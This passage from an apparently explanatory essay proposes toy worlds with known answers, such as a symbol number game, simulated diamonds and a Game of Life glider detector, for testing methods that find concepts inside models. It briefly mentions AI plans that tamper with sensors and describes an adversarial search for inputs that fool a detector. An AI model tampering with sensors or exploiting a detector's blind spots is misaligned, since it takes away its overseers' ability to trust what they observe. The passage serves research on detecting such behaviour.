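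No strategy in the table has a "Yes" for search. The latest common cause comes closest, since its designers wanted it to catch plans that tamper with sensors, but it needs explanations that nobody can yet find for realistic models. Watching for model splintering isn't in the table because it doesn't locate a concept by itself. Designers could add it to any strategy in the table to flag ambiguous cases, which would help most with samples, since a sample belongs to many kinds at once.

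### Toy worlds with an answer key

In a small artificial world, the designers know what everything is, so they can hide the answers from a strategy and check its results.

| World | What to ask for | What a good strategy returns |
|---|---|---|
| The number game with symbols in place of numbers | "Corner" | The right four symbols |
| The same game | "Top-left corner" | Four equally good candidates |
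| The number game with a winning sum of 16 | "Centre" | No such thing |
| The patient who may sit or stand | "Harm" | The right risk for each action the robot can take |
| Simulated atoms, before and after the agent learns of isotopes | "Diamond" | The same verdict on ordinary diamonds, and a question about carbon-14 |
| A neural network with random weights | Any concept that networks have to learn | Nothing found |

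The number game is especially convenient. Nine symbols can replace the numbers in 362,880 ways, and each set of winning triples results from eight of them, so there are 45,360 different versions to test. A strategy that picked four symbols at random would find the corners one time in 126, so three correct answers in a row would happen by luck about once in 2 million attempts.

The Game of Life could test whether a detector stays reliable when a program searches for its mistakes. Designers would train a network to predict a few cells, and the strategy would have to produce a glider detector from that network alone. Another program would then search through 100,000 starting patterns for ones that trigger the detector when no glider is present. Because the designers know the rules, they could run every pattern that triggered the detector and count the mistakes. If the detector errs on 1 in 10,000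 random patterns, about ten mistakes would be expected by chance, and many more would show that a directed search finds errors faster.

A strategy that fails in such a world is unlikely to do better in ours, but success there is weaker evidence that it will work in ours, because gliders and corners have sharp definitions and nobody's interests depend on where their boundaries lie. To test a law about promises, designers would need a world whose inhabitants make promises, rely on them and sometimes break them. The designers would still have to decide which doubtful cases counted.
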